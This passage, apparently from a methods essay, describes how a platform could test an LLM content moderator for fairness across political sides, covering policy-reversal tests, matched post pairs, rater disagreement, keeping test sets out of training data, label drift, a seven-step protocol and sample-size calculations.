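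A platform can reuse old posts by reversing the policy's rules, so that a memorised label gives the wrong answer. For example, one version of the policy could ban calls for exclusion and permit criticism of immigration policy, while another does the opposite. One reversal isn't enough, because the result can depend on how the rules are changed. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions in their codebook on political violence in ten different ways, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 13% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar test with images, in which existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the changed rule.

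Generated pairs cost almost nothing, so a platform can write new ones for every test. Starting with real posts and changing the party is better than using templates, because sentences built from templates sound alike.

Live traffic gives the most realistic results. But at the 2.7% violation rate that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, a platform would have to label about 18,500 random posts to find 500 violations, and only some of those would be political. When they selected posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated, 35% broke the rules, a rate at which finding 500 violations would take fewer than 1,500 posts. Selecting posts this way favours the kinds of violation that Bluesky already moderated, so a platform should report results from the random and selected samples separately.

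People's time costs far more than running the model. A commercial model cost $17 to $63 to run on all 4,000 of the researchers' posts, or at most about 1.6 cents a post, when the prompt contained only written policy.

### Secrecy and stale labels

If a platform publishes its test pairs, the next model may train on them, but keeping them secret makes the results harder to trust. When a platform announces that its model treated 99% of secret pairs equally, nobody outside the platform can tell whether the pairs were difficult or all trivially easy.

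*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions two ways to help keep tests out of training data. One is to attach a unique string of characters to a test so that developers can filter it out, which depends on their cooperation. The other is to avoid posting tests as plain text. Majumdar and colleagues share their posts only with researchers who have non-commercial purposes, partly because the material is graphic. This restriction slows leaks but also limits who can check the work.

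A platform could publish its method and a digital fingerprint of the test set before running the test. Outsiders couldn't learn anything useful about the posts from the fingerprint, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. After retiring the set, the platform could release it with users' personal details removed, so that outsiders could check the fingerprint and examine the pairs. An independent body should choose the posts, since outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether the platform chose them fairly. The platform could still see the posts once that body submitted them to the platform's model, so the body would need new ones for each round.

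Labels also go out of date, because events can change how raters would judge the same words. A phrase may be an ordinary demand in March and a party's slogan by May, or a joke about a candidate may read as a threat after someone attacks that candidate. If 3% of labels became wrong each month, about 17% would be wrong after six months, and a model that judged every post correctly would be marked wrong on those posts. A platform can estimate the real rate by having raters judge a sample of old posts again, which it may need to do every week during a campaign. Matched pairs need fewer corrections, although an election can make a pair unequal by changing which party is in power.

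### A protocol

A platform could combine these remedies as follows.

1. **Write the policy and freeze it.** The policy's writers include the defaults for unclear cases. They also approve two paraphrases with the same meaning and prepare two altered versions, one that narrows a rule and one that widens it. For each altered version, they state which kinds of post should get a new verdict.

2. **Collect fresh posts.** The platform takes a random sample from after the model's training cut-off and adds a separate sample of political posts likely to be disputed. It keeps the thread and any profile details that the deployed model would receive.

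3. **Have people with different politics label the posts.** Nine trained raters could judge each post independently, three from the left, three from the right and three from neither side. Each names the rule that decided the case. For 1,000 posts, at a minute per judgement, this takes 150 hours.

4. **Keep the disagreements.** The platform records all nine votes instead of reducing them to one label.

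5. **Prepare the pairs.** Staff change the political side in real posts, and raters from both sides reject any pair that the policy could reasonably treat differently.

6. **Run the deployed system.** The test uses the full prompt, the usual settings and the real threshold for removal, and the test posts arrive among ordinary ones.

7. **Report each property separately.** The platform gives separate results for posts that divided the raters and posts that did not.

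The fourth step matters because many datasets discard contested posts. Baumann and colleagues describe a set of tweets about repealing Section 230, an American law central to content moderation, that kept only tweets on which all the annotators agreed. Majumdar and colleagues settled disagreements with a third opinion. Their annotators agreed well on whether posts were safe (a kappa of 0.81), but when two of them judged which of two models had made the better decision on disputed posts, kappa was only 0.27. The researchers acknowledge that they had no expert moderators, who they say would be especially useful for political posts.

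Nine votes still give only a rough measure of disagreement. If 20% of all moderators would dissent on a type of post, at least eight of nine raters would still agree about 44% of the time. A platform that called posts "settled" on that basis would often be wrong, so it should publish the distribution of votes. The votes would also provide the missing baseline for how often trained raters with different politics disagree.

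The results would look like this:

| Property | What the platform compares | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Two runs with the same prompt | Flip rate |
| Wording stability | The policy and its two paraphrases | Flip rate, next to the rate for repeated runs |
| Like-case parity | The two posts in each pair | Net gap and share of pairs treated unequally |
| Agreement with people | The model's verdicts and the raters' votes | Agreement with each political group, next to agreement between the groups |
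| Policy responsiveness | The original policy and its altered versions | Share of verdicts that changed when they should have, and share that changed when they shouldn't |
| Stability across versions | The old and new models | Flip rate, and how many changes went towards removal |

Combining these figures into one score could make even a model that allows every post look consistent.

### How many pairs

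The parity test needs enough pairs to reveal a gap that matters. Let d be the share of pairs that the model treats unequally and g the net gap between the two sides. For McNemar's test, the approximate number of pairs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g if it exists. Suppose the model treats 6% of pairs unequally, flagging only the attack on the left in 4% and only the attack on the right in 2%. Then d is 0.06 and g is 0.02:

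n = 7.85 × (0.06 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,170

About 70 of the 1,170 pairs would get unequal treatment, typically 47 favoring one side and 23 the other. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,700 pairs if 6% still get unequal treatment. Contested posts also require more pairs, because the model's verdicts on them are less stable. If 20% of pairs get unequal treatment, detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,900.

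The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same sentence are not, because the model is likely to treat them similarly. With ten pairs per sentence and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the platform would need 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 2,200 instead of 1,170. Running the same pair several times doesn't add independent evidence either.

Even with 1,170 pairs, the test would miss a real two-point gap one time in five, so the platform should also publish a confidence interval. If 6% of the pairs were treated unequally, split evenly between the two sides, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4 points against one side to 1.4 points against the other. The 2,340 verdicts would cost less than $40 at the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid.
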